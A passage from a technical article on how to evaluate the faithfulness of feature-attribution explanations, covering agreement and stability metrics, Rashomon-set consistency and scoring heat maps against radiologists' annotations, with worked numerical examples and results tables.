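If we add a third column, x₃, that always equals x₁, and leave the model unchanged, the model still ignores x₃. An explanation that names x₃ nevertheless gets the same AXE score as one that names x₁, about 1.0, because AXE finds the same neighbours and makes the same predictions from either column. That explanation is wrong about the model, since changing x₃ alone never changes the output. With enough noise, PGI gets this case right.

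The result follows from the algorithm, and a close correlate would score almost as well as an exact copy. In an audit, AXE could give a high score to an explanation that names race when the model uses postcode. It could also give a low score to an explanation that names a feature the model does use. Suppose the model that computes x₁ − x₂ to cancel noise outputs 1 when the difference is positive. The model needs x₂, but x₂ alone doesn't help predict the output, so with n = 1 an explanation that names x₂ scores at chance.

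AXE thus matches Chen and colleagues' observational rule, which credits a feature for the information it carries, while removal tests match the interventional rule. The third principle makes the observational rule hard to avoid, because if x₁ and x₃ never differ in the data, only an input unlike the data can show which of them the model uses.

### Unsettled requirements or unreliable metrics?

One possible explanation for this disagreement is that the metrics are bad. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use removal tests to rank explainers. In a 2025 study, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover judged that some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

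*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* quotes that judgement but offers a different diagnosis. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but a list of important features can be read as several different claims: that the output depends on the features, that they are enough to produce it, or that the numbers attached to them predict how it will change. The paper rewrites eight scores in a common form with three choices: which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a good response, and how to combine the results. It argues that the scores differ because their designers made these choices differently, and that each choice has to be justified by the explanation's purpose.

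The paper's example is the notice American lenders must send rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley calculation assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed item. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. A lender can reasonably use the Shapley ranking to divide responsibility, but an applicant looking for a mistake that substantially raised the score has reason to prefer a removal test.

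The paper's diagnosis that the scores define different quantities is convincing for conflicts like this one. The scores for the model that returns the larger of two features are exact, so better measurement could not reconcile them. The paper's general argument against measurement error is weaker, because a score with an exact formula can still be a poor indicator of what its users want to know. That argument relies on each rewritten score reproducing the original exactly, but a faulty thermometer also defines a quantity exactly, which is its own reading.

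The paper allows that some choices, including the values that replace removed features, may either reflect the explanation's purpose or introduce scoring error. One workable way to tell which is to ask whether the resulting comparison answers a question someone has. In the lending case, comparing the applicant with a person who just qualified answers a useful question, and a different one from comparing the applicant with an excellent borrower. But nobody who asks why a network classified an image as a bird wants to know how it responds to a black square. If an explainer's rank depends on whether the square is black or grey, that dependence is scoring error, which the explanation's purpose cannot justify.

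## What do agreement and stability show?

The result of a removal test depends on what replaces the removed features. Some researchers avoid choosing a replacement by comparing explanations with each other, which doesn't require a reference explanation. They compare two explainers on one prediction (agreement), one explainer on two similar inputs (stability), or one explainer on two models trained for the same task (consistency).

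### Six ways to count agreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several explainers to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different explainers could not be compared. The data scientists instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues based six metrics on these comparisons.

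Suppose two explainers return these attributions for one loan decision with five features:

A = (−6, 5, 4, 2, 1)

B = (7, 3, 5, 1, 2)

A ranks the features 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by absolute size, and B ranks them 1, 3, 2, 5, 4. The first four metrics below use only the top k features, here with k = 3.

| Metric | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top 3 that both explanations include | 3/3 = 1 |
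| Rank agreement | Share that both include at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both include with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 8/10 = 0.8 |

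This pair gets the best possible score on one metric and the worst on another. Both explainers select the same three features, but the most important one counts in the applicant's favor in one explanation and against the applicant in the other.

Agreement values are also hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on COMPAS, a dataset about American criminal defendants that has seven features in their version. Any two top-five lists from seven features share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and two random rankings average 0.71. For news sentences, they compared the top 11 of about 44 words, where random rankings average 0.25.

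Krishna and colleagues tested six explainers on eight models and four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. For a news classifier, rank agreement was below 0.1 in most cases. On images, the results depended on whether the explainers scored segments or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates the values by sampling, had a rank correlation of 0.90 over segments, but two gradient-based explainers had a correlation of 0.001 over pixels.

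They also showed people conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

### What disagreement can prove and agreement cannot

In the COMPAS tests, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input and multiplies it by the difference between the two. But both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second.

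This is what we would expect if all four methods worked properly, because the gradient and SmoothGrad estimate slopes, while gradient × input and integrated gradients estimate contributions. For the linear model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10), the gradient is (3, 1), which ranks x₁ first, while gradient × input is (3, 10), which ranks x₂ first. Both results are exact, but their rank correlation is −1.

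Krishna and colleagues found similar or stronger disagreement for neural networks than for logistic regression. They suggest that complex models are harder to explain, so explainers are more likely to produce different false explanations. That may be part of the reason, but even correct explainers would disagree on a curved function, because the slope at a point and the average slope along a path are different quantities.

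*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists five choices that can make explainers measure different things: how the explainer represents an absent feature, what it compares the input with, which path it follows, which nearby inputs it samples, and what quantity it passes back through the network. If two explainers differ on any of these, their disagreement alone doesn't show that either is wrong.

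If they match, disagreement is informative. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two explanations and a_f the one correct attribution that both are trying to compute. By the triangle inequality,

‖e₁ − e₂‖ ≤ ‖e₁ − a_f‖ + ‖e₂ − a_f‖

If the explanations are a distance of 4 apart, at least one of them has an explainer error of 2 or more. KernelSHAP and an exact Shapley calculation with the same treatment of absent features target the same values, so any gap between them is explainer error. A small distance does not guarantee small errors. When e₁ equals e₂, the two errors are identical, and they can be any size.

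Nevertheless, some researchers treat agreement as evidence of accuracy. An online catalogue of explanation scores from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists papers in which researchers take high agreement to mean that explainers are converging on a reliable explanation, and others in which they use SHAP or another accepted explainer as the reference. It also cites a warning by Kumar and colleagues that checking one explainer against another may spread their shared biases.

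A shared baseline is one source of such bias. Suppose a lender's model computes income minus five times the number of past defaults, and an applicant has an income of 4 and no defaults. With a baseline of zero, gradient × input and integrated gradients both return (4, 0), so they agree perfectly and attribute nothing to defaults. But if the average applicant has an income of 3 and one default, having no defaults adds 5 points to this applicant's score relative to the average, while income adds only 1.

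Explainers can also agree on a false explanation because they share a sampling scheme. Some models in the AXE experiments used race or sex on realistic records and a harmless decoy feature on unrealistic ones. If two explainers probe such a model with the same kind of unrealistic record, both will report that it relies on the decoy. Their agreement would make the false explanation look better supported.

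The high agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP on images is limited evidence for the same reason. Both explainers work by switching image segments on and off, and they used the same segments. Agreement between explainers that share fewer assumptions is better evidence because they are less likely to make the same mistake. Researchers would need to know how the explainers' errors are related to say how much better.

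### Producing consensus

Another response to disagreement is to train the model itself so that explainers agree about it, as Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) do in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*. They add a term to the usual training loss that penalises low correlation between two explanations of the same input. A weight, λ, sets how much consensus counts relative to accuracy.

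They trained models on three tabular datasets, using the gradient and integrated gradients as explainers. On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between these two explainers rose from 87% to 96% on unseen examples. It also rose for explainers not used in training, from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

A model trained for consensus may have learned to make explainers agree on nonsense. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this by adding random junk columns to the data. LIME put at least one junk column in its top five for 11.8% of electricity examples without consensus training and 9.1% with it. Five columns chosen at random would include a junk column more than 98% of the time. This rules out the crudest failure, but it doesn't show that the explainers order the genuine features correctly, because two explainers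 can both ignore the junk columns and still make the same mistake about the rest.

The higher agreement comes from a change in the model, not from better explainers. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that consensus training made the models closer to linear, which would bring the slope at a point closer to the average slope along a path. Linearity does not fully explain the improvement, because weight decay also made the networks more linear but barely improved agreement. The researchers say that consensus makes the choice of explainer matter less but does not in itself make a model more interpretable. This helps someone who has yet to deploy a model, but not someone trying to find out why an existing model rejected an applicant.

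Averaging several explanations does not change the model, but it helps only when the explainers estimate the same quantity and make independent errors, which partly cancel. If the explainers share a misleading baseline, the average keeps the resulting error. If they estimate different quantities, the average estimates none of them. For the linear model above, averaging the slopes (3, 1) and the contributions (3, 10) gives (3, 5.5), which is neither.

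### Small changes in the input

Stability scores rest on the idea that similar inputs should have similar explanations. A common measure is the local Lipschitz ratio, which Akhavan Rahnama discusses under the name continuity. The tester takes an input x, looks at nearby inputs x′ within a chosen radius, and finds the largest value of

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where e(x) is the explanation of x. A low ratio counts as good.

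Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk as f(x) = |x|, where x is the patient's temperature in degrees above normal, and the explanation is the gradient. The gradient is 1 when x is positive and −1 when it is negative. Between x = 0.01 and x = −0.01, the explanation changes by 2 and the input by 0.02, so the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input is 100. Between 0.001 and −0.001, the ratio is 1,000. An explainer that returns 5 for every patient has a ratio of 0, the best possible score.

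Yet the gradient is exactly right, because warming the first patient raises the risk and warming the second lowers it. The model isn't wrong either if risk really does rise in both directions, and its outputs for the two patients are identical.

The result also depends on what the explainer is meant to compute. Gradient × input multiplies x by the slope, which gives |x|. This is 0.01 for both patients, so the ratio between them is 0, and it never exceeds 1 for any pair of inputs. Two faithful explanations of the same model can therefore have very different stability scores. Dividing every attribution by ten also divides the ratio by ten, without making the explanation any more or less informative.

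Ju and colleagues make the general objection that an explanation may change because the model's computation has changed. Sinha and colleagues had attacked LIME and integrated gradients by replacing fewer than 10% of the words in a text, on average, without changing the model's predicted label. The rank correlation between explanations fell by more than 20%, and they concluded that the explainers were fragile. Ju and colleagues reply that small edits are known to change what neural networks do. They add that an unchanged label is weak evidence that the model's reasoning stayed the same, since with two classes even a model that reasoned at random would keep its label half the time.

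A stricter test could require the model's probability to stay the same, not just its label. This would exclude some cases where the computation changed, but the temperature example shows that even identical outputs don't guarantee the computation stayed the same.

Akhavan Rahnama raises the same difficulty for inputs near a decision boundary, where a little noise can sharply change the model's output and the explanation with it. There is no agreed ratio above which an explanation counts as unstable.

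### How the model's smoothness affects the score

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, work out how much of an explainer's stability comes from the model. They define an explainer's astuteness as the probability that its explanations for two inputs no more than r apart differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs. They similarly call a model smooth if, with high probability, its outputs for two nearby inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them.

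They prove a lower bound on astuteness that depends on how smooth the model is. In the simplest case, the model's output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs, including inputs where the explainer has removed features. If there are d features and distance is Euclidean, the exact SHAP explanation then never changes by more than 2√d·L times that distance. With four features and L = 1, the limit is 4 times the distance. They prove similar limits for RISE and for explainers that remove one feature at a time.

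The proof works because these explainers combine the model's outputs, so the explanations change slowly when the outputs do. The plain gradient's stability depends instead on how fast the slope changes. The temperature model has L = 1, but its gradient can still jump from −1 to 1.

Khan and colleagues tested the idea by training a four-layer network three times on the same data, once with a strong constraint on L, once with a weak one and once with none. All three explainers they tried were more stable on the strongly constrained network. The explainers had not changed, so they can't be the reason for the improvement.

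Their comparison of SHAP and LIME clearly shows the dependence on the model. The table gives the area under the astuteness curve for λ between 0.1 and 1.1, where a higher value means greater stability.

| Dataset | Neural network: SHAP | Neural network: LIME | Logistic regression: SHAP | Logistic regression: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.198 | **0.379** | **0.209** | 0.029 |
| Home loans | 0.130 | **0.506** | **0.177** | 0.045 |
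| COMPAS | 0.276 | **0.515** | 0.160 | **0.352** |
| Adult income | 0.085 | **0.206** | **0.114** | 0.042 |

LIME is more stable on all four neural networks, but SHAP is more stable on three of the four logistic regressions. Some of the difference may reflect the size of the numbers each explainer returns, but which one is more stable still depends on the model as well as the explainers.

Some instability does come from the explainer. Khan and colleagues point out that LIME for tabular data can sort each feature's values into bins before explaining a prediction. Two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, while two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge can get completely different ones, however smooth the model is. The theorem can be used to detect some errors of this kind. If a model is known to have L = 1 everywhere and a SHAP program exceeds the limit for exact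 SHAP, the program has made an error. Staying under the limit is little evidence that a program is correct, because the explainer that always returns 5 also stays under it.

### The case for stable explanations

Khan and colleagues imagine two patients with the same diagnosis, identical symptoms and similar backgrounds. A clinician would expect the same factors to explain both predictions. If the explanations differ, the clinician may reasonably find them useless, even if both are faithful.

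This is a good argument that users need stability, but it doesn't show that stability measures faithfulness. If the model handles the two patients differently, an explainer that gives them similar explanations hides a difference the clinician would want to know about. Khan and colleagues accept that robustness can conflict with correctness, and regard robustness as only one part of a reliable explanation.

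The argument better supports choosing a smoother model. Suppose the hospital replaces |x| with √(x² + 0.01). The new model's output stays within 0.1 of the old one's. Its gradient at ±0.01 is about ±0.1, so the ratio between the two patients falls from 100 to about 10, and the gradient is still exact. The clinician gets explanations that are faithful and more stable, but the model is slightly less accurate if |x| was the right rule.

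### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Researchers also compare explanations across models trained for the same task. A Rashomon set is a collection of such models that perform about equally well. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. One model returns x₁, another returns x₂, and a third returns their average. All three are equally accurate on this data, but their correct attributions at the input (1, 1) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). An explainer that gave all three the same explanation would be wrong about at least two of them.

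*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how much SHAP values differ between models that predict the same label. The study trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP values on the test cases where all five models agreed. The rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

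A plausible reason for the gap is that tree-based and linear models can learn different relationships from the same data. If income depends on education multiplied by experience, trees can learn the product, while a linear model has to spread the effect over separate features. On COMPAS, the explanation for one tree-based model ranked prior convictions first, while the explanation for the logistic regression ranked age first. Both explanations may be correct about their own models.

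The size of the gap is less certain. The study computed SHAP values with an exact algorithm for the trees and a sampling algorithm for the logistic regression, so the explainer changed along with the model. When Thackshanaramana used LIME on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes the drop to LIME's linear approximations, which make different models look more alike, but the different SHAP algorithms could also have contributed.

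A follow-up experiment was meant to rule out chance variation in training. XGBoost models, which are tree-based, had SHAP correlations of exactly 1 when trained on the same data with different random seeds. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the seeds probably produced identical models, and the result is little evidence about ordinary retraining. In comparisons between two neural networks with the same architecture, the correlation was below 0.5 in 34.4% of cases.

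Consistency can vary with the explainer as well as the model. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's heat maps before and after fine-tuning. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. They scored the overlap between the highlighted regions, where 1 means the regions are identical.

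| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | **0.777** | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | **0.690** |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The top two networks swap places when the explainer changes. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the explainer, and the table supports them. They also say that using only correctly classified images isolates genuine changes in the explanations. This removes cases where the answer changed, but Ju and colleagues' objection still applies because fine-tuning altered the networks' weights, and a correct label before and after doesn't show that the computation stayed the same. High overlap could mean that the computation stayed the same or that the explainer failed to detect a change.

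### Can a score tell such models apart?

If two models reach the same predictions for different reasons, a good score should be highest for different explanations in each case. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that agreement metrics fail to do this. For example, two linear models might have coefficients (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3), with the coefficients used as the reference. Any explanation that gives both features positive scores and ranks the first higher gets a perfect score for both models, although the first feature matters relatively more in the first model.

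The example shows that these metrics ignore the sizes of attributions, but they still depend on the model. If the second model's coefficients were (0.3, 0.7), the metrics would favour the opposite ranking. They stop depending on the model when the reference is fixed, such as a marked region in a photograph, because the same explanation then scores highest whichever model it describes.

Rawal and colleagues also cite the tests in which AXE detected decoy explanations that PGI and PGU often missed. But the models in those tests all rely on the same protected feature for realistic inputs, and a score passed if it still favoured the same, correct explanation. The tests did not check whether a score could detect when models use different features.

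AXE can't do that when the models' outputs on the dataset are identical, because it uses no other information about a model. A removal test sometimes can, but only by using inputs that never occur in the data.

Some researchers prefer to combine explanations across a Rashomon set. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proposes aggregating a set of explanations and defines faithfulness as closeness to the true relationships in the data. To motivate this approach, Li generated credit scores from a known linear rule and trained five kinds of model, all with low error. The table shows the average size of each feature's SHAP value; the last row averages the five models.

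| | Credit history | Inquiries | Late payments | Credit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 31.3 | 37.5 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| Random forest | 29.6 | 35.8 | 22.4 | 24.0 |
| Support vector machine | 27.7 | 35.6 | 22.9 | 22.7 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 30.5 | 36.5 | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| Convolutional network | 35.4 | 37.8 | 25.4 | 22.6 |
| Recurrent network | 31.4 | 41.8 | 22.1 | 23.7 |
| Mean of the five | 30.9 | 37.5 | 23.2 | 23.4 |

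The mean is closer to the true rule overall than any single model's values, because the models' errors partly cancel. This makes it useful for studying what determines credit scores, but less useful to someone whose score came from the convolutional network. If the SHAP values are accurate, that network gives credit history a weight of 35.4, and the mean understates it by 4.5.

Thackshanaramana's proposed reliability score has a similar limitation. The score averages the correlations between several models' explanations of one case, and Thackshanaramana treats a result below 0.5 as a reason not to rely on any single explanation. A low result is a useful warning that the choice of model affected the stated reasons. But only one model decided the case, and an explanation of that model can be entirely correct even when the other models' explanations differ.

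### Repeated runs on one model

LIME and KernelSHAP use random samples, so they can return different explanations on different runs for the same model and input. This variation must be explainer error, because neither the model nor the input has changed. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, doesn't separate this case from variation between inputs. It defines consistency as getting the same explanation when inputs are "only slightly varied or the same", but the correct explanation may change when the input does.

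Taking more samples usually reduces this error. Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling explainers until their results settled, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended, so random variation probably explains little of the disagreement they found.

Repeated runs reveal only part of the explainer error, however. For one feature, the average squared error over many runs is

average squared error = (average explanation − correct value)² + variance between runs

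We can estimate the variance from the runs, but not the first term, because it depends on the unknown correct value. Thackshanaramana ran the exact SHAP algorithm for trees ten times on the same input and found no variation, but an explainer that returned 5 for every feature would also show none.

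## When an explanation is compared with human annotation, who is being graded?

Rerunning an explainer on the same input cannot reveal an error that recurs every time. To measure such an error, researchers need a correct answer to compare the explanation with, and they often use the parts of each input that people have marked as justifying its label.

### Scoring against a mask or a set of words

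For images, an annotator outlines a set of pixels, called a mask. In the pointing game, the tester finds the brightest pixel in the heat map and counts a hit if it lies inside the mask. The hit rate is the share of cases with a hit.

Overlap scores use more of the map. The tester keeps all the pixels above a threshold and computes the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels both kept and outlined) / (pixels kept, outlined or both)

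If the mask has 100 pixels and the tester keeps 400, including all 100, the IoU is only 0.25. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask, so it needs no threshold. For rank accuracy, the tester takes as many top-ranked pixels as the mask contains and reports the share that lie inside it.

For text, annotators mark words, and researchers call the marked words a rationale. Suppose an annotator marks "superb" and "acting" in "a slow start but superb acting", and an explanation ranks "superb", "but" and "slow" highest. One of its three words is in the rationale, so precision is 1/3. It finds one of the two marked words, so recall is 1/2. The F1 score combines the two:

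F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 0.4

Yet the explanation may be exactly right about the model, which could have learned that praise often follows "but".

The equation from the first section shows what goes into such a score. For example, a model might be trained to detect pneumothorax, a lung collapsed by air that has leaked around it, in X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so the model can learn to rely on the tube. We can divide an X-ray into three parts, which are the collapsed area, the tube and everything else. The labelling rule uses only the collapsed area, so a_g = (1, 0, 0). The model relies mostly on the tube, so a_f = (0.4, 0.6, 0). The explanation is e = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and an annotator who outlined too large an area supplies r = (0.8, 0, 0.2).

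| Region | Explainer error | Model error | Label error | Total e − r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed area | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Chest tube | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Everything else | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

All three errors affect the total, and two of them cancel in the last row. The pointing game then adds scoring error. If the brightest pixel lies in the region with the most credit, this explanation scores a hit, while the faithful one, (0.4, 0.6, 0), scores a miss.

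*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Suppose every X-ray with a fracture carries the letter R, every other X-ray carries the letter L, and a network reads only the letters. An explainer that correctly highlights the letter never scores a hit, while one that highlights random pieces of bone sometimes does.

### A model that often does without the question

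Ju and colleagues showed in 2021 that a real model can depend on its input in ways that people would not. They trained BERT on RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset in which the model reads a document and a question and chooses among several answers. It got 65.7% right. They then replaced every question with an empty string, without retraining the model, and it still gave the same answer 64.0% of the time. It kept 68.4% of its correct answers and 55.4% of its wrong ones. In most of the cases where the answer stayed the same, the model's confidence fell by less than 0.1.

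These figures imply that the model answered about 45% of the exercises correctly without seeing the question (0.657 × 0.684). A person explaining an answer would normally refer to the question. A faithful explanation of this model might assign little importance to the question, and would then score badly against the person's annotations.

The experiment is itself a removal test, so it shows only that the model often did not need the question, not that the model ignored the question when it was there. If the question and the answer options each point to the same answer, deleting either one does not change the model's answer, and an explainer that averages over many deletions could still give the question credit. Ju and colleagues claim only that faithful explanations may conflict with human reasons, but that possibility is enough to make a low score ambiguous.

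Many explainers never use human annotations, so Ju and colleagues think that when the output of one of these explainers matches an annotation, the match can reflect the model's own reasoning. They don't accept that a mismatch shows the explainer is bad.

### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven explainers on networks that detect ten findings in chest X-rays. They trained the networks on CheXpert, a large public collection, using whole-image labels without outlines of the findings. Each model they explained was an ensemble of 30 networks.

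Two radiologists outlined the findings in the test images to provide the reference masks. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which showed how closely one expert matches another. Saporta and colleagues based their main comparison on cases where the model had correctly detected the finding, so that the model's wrong predictions would not lower the explainers' scores.

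Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 network generally did best, but on average its hit rate was 29.4% lower than the radiologists' and its IoU 26.6% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its hit rate was 65.9% lower and its IoU 76.2% lower. The model detected support devices such as tubes very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heat map's brightest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

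Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether the model or the explainer is responsible for a mismatch. Restricting the test to correct predictions doesn't settle this, because a network can correctly detect a pneumothorax by relying on the chest tube. Some of their results suggest that the model matters. Grad-CAM came closer to the human outlines when the model was more confident, and its IoU was lower on a single network than on the ensemble for every finding. But replacing the ensemble with a single network may also change how accurately Grad-CAM describes the model.

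Wienholt and colleagues come closer to an answer, because they built MedicalPatchNet, a model whose explanation is exact by design. It cuts each X-ray into 64 squares, scores each square separately with the same network, and averages the scores. This average determines the prediction, so each square's contribution is exactly its score divided by 64. The model classified the ten findings about as well as a standard network of the same type, with an AUC of 0.907 against 0.908.

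The table compares its hit rate with others measured against the same radiologists' outlines. The figures for DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer come from *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026). The radiologists' own rates differ because Chapagai and colleagues pooled 520 findings, whereas Wienholt and colleagues averaged over ten types of finding.

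| Model | Explanation | Hit rate | Radiologists' hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalPatchNet | Contribution of each square | 0.485 | 0.814 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | Grad-CAM | 0.376 | 0.814 |
| DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM | 0.575 | 0.888 |
| Vision transformer | Grad-CAM | 0.381 | 0.888 |

An exact explanation thus scored 33 points below the radiologists. The maps can optionally be smoothed by shifting the image, which makes them slightly less exact, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. Most of the shortfall must come from the model, the outlines or the scoring. The 11-point lead over Grad-CAM can't be attributed to the explainer alone, because the two maps describe different models.

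Part of the gap may arise because radiologists and models mark different parts of the heart. To mark an enlarged heart, radiologists outline the whole heart, and their chosen point fell inside the reference outline 97% of the time. A model may need only the edges of the heart to judge its width, and a peak on the edge can easily fall outside the outline. Wienholt and colleagues consider both behaviours reasonable. The equation counts the difference as model error if the labelling rule refers to the whole heart and as label error if it refers to the edges, but the label "enlarged heart" doesn't specify which.

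For the vision transformer, the explainer is probably partly responsible. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each explanation concentrated on the chest. Grad-CAM's values correlated only weakly with those of LIME and SHAP (0.08 to 0.22), while LIME's and SHAP's correlated much more strongly with each other (0.51 to 0.62). That agreement is somewhat informative because the two methods work differently. LIME blanks out segments, while this version of SHAP averages gradients.

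### Grading the model and the explainer together

Baniecki and colleagues conclude that comparisons with human masks mainly evaluate the model. Their evidence includes the atelectasis experiment described earlier, in which fine-tuning the network changed Grad-CAM's hit rate while its predictions stayed about as accurate. The effect was even larger for an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest. The hit rate went from 0.36 to either 0.93 or 0.00, depending on the direction of fine-tuning, while the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.87 in both cases.

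They therefore propose scoring each model and explainer as a pair:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model with an extra penalty on the squared distance between its heat maps and the masks.
2. Fine-tune another copy with the masks inverted, which pushes the heat maps outside the outlines.
3. Subtract the second copy's mass or rank accuracy from the first's, and average over the images.

A large difference means someone could make the system's explanations look much better or worse by retraining the model. Baniecki and colleagues tested three architectures with four explainers. The difference in rank accuracy ranged from about zero for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, to 0.243 for SmoothGrad on one of the transformers.

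These results don't support the claim that the model is the main thing being graded. In a regression on the differences, changing the architecture shifted the difference by up to 0.058, while changing the explainer shifted it by up to 0.082. The regression doesn't refute the claim either, because it measures how far retraining can move the maps rather than how well they matched the masks before retraining. A small difference is also hard to interpret, because heat maps that barely respond to the model would produce one too. And training towards the masks and training away from them did not always leave the predictions equally accurate. For one DenseNet with integrated gradients, the AUC was 0.759 after training towards the masks and 0.605 after training away.

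A joint score makes sense for a hospital buying a classifier and its heat maps as one product, but it is less useful to the developer, who needs to know which part to fix.

### How reliable are the marks?

The first section reported that about 12% of ImageNet's original validation labels are wrong. Volkov and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how the dataset was built. An image's label typically comes from the search query that retrieved it, and often does not describe the most prominent object. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a sweatshirt. If a network relies on the keyboard to predict "computer mouse", a faithful heat map would highlight the keyboard and be scored as a miss, even though the label is correct.

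The share of wrong labels varies widely between collections of difficult images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard have a wrong label, or 44% after correcting for the judges' own error rates. In a sample of 600 images from ImageNet-A, both judges agreed that 4.0% were mislabelled, and at least one judge called 15.8% mislabelled. If a model is counted as failing on an image because the label is wrong, anyone who collects the model's failures to study their explanations will also collect wrong labels.

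Medical labels have similar problems. Chapagai and colleagues trained their models on a National Institutes of Health collection whose labels come from the text of radiology reports. They suspect that some of the models' apparent false alarms are real findings that the labels missed. A heat map for such a case would highlight a real lesion, but the scorer would treat it as the explanation of a mistake.

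Experts also disagree about where a finding is, even when they know it is there. In Saporta and colleagues' benchmark, the point radiologists marked fell inside the reference outline only 51% of the time for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, and 56% of the time for lung opacity. For consolidation, Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% higher than the radiologists', probably because consolidation is hard to outline rather than because Grad-CAM outlines it better than radiologists can. Annotators who mark the decisive words in hate speech also agree only moderately, as the first section described.

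Some researchers record where experts look instead of asking them to draw boundaries. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, used eye-tracking data from five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM matched the gaze maps about as well as the radiologists matched each other. Eye tracking avoids the problem of drawing a boundary, but radiologists also look at places to rule things out, so their gaze does not show which regions supported the diagnosis.

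Masks can also be incomplete. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to mark every object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from context, so the result depended on how hard each person looked. They now ask only for objects that a viewer notices immediately. This rule is sensible, but a network may well use the small objects the annotators leave out.

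Suppose every X-ray in a test shows two identical lesions, and the annotator overlooks one of them in a quarter of the images. Suppose also that a perfect model uses both lesions equally, and a perfect explainer's brightest pixel is equally likely to fall on either. In the incompletely annotated images, that pixel will fall on the overlooked lesion half the time, so the expected hit rate is 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. A tester who assumed the annotations were complete would attribute the missing 12.5 percentage points to the explainer or the model.

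*Position* (2026), which argues that every ground truth is a human construction, recommends building several references for the same problem and comparing the results on each. With several annotators, a tester can score an explanation against each person's marks instead of a majority vote. If the ranking of two explainers depends on whose marks the tester uses, it isn't reliable. Even a ranking that stays the same could be wrong, because the annotators may share a mistake.

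### Annotations that can be guessed

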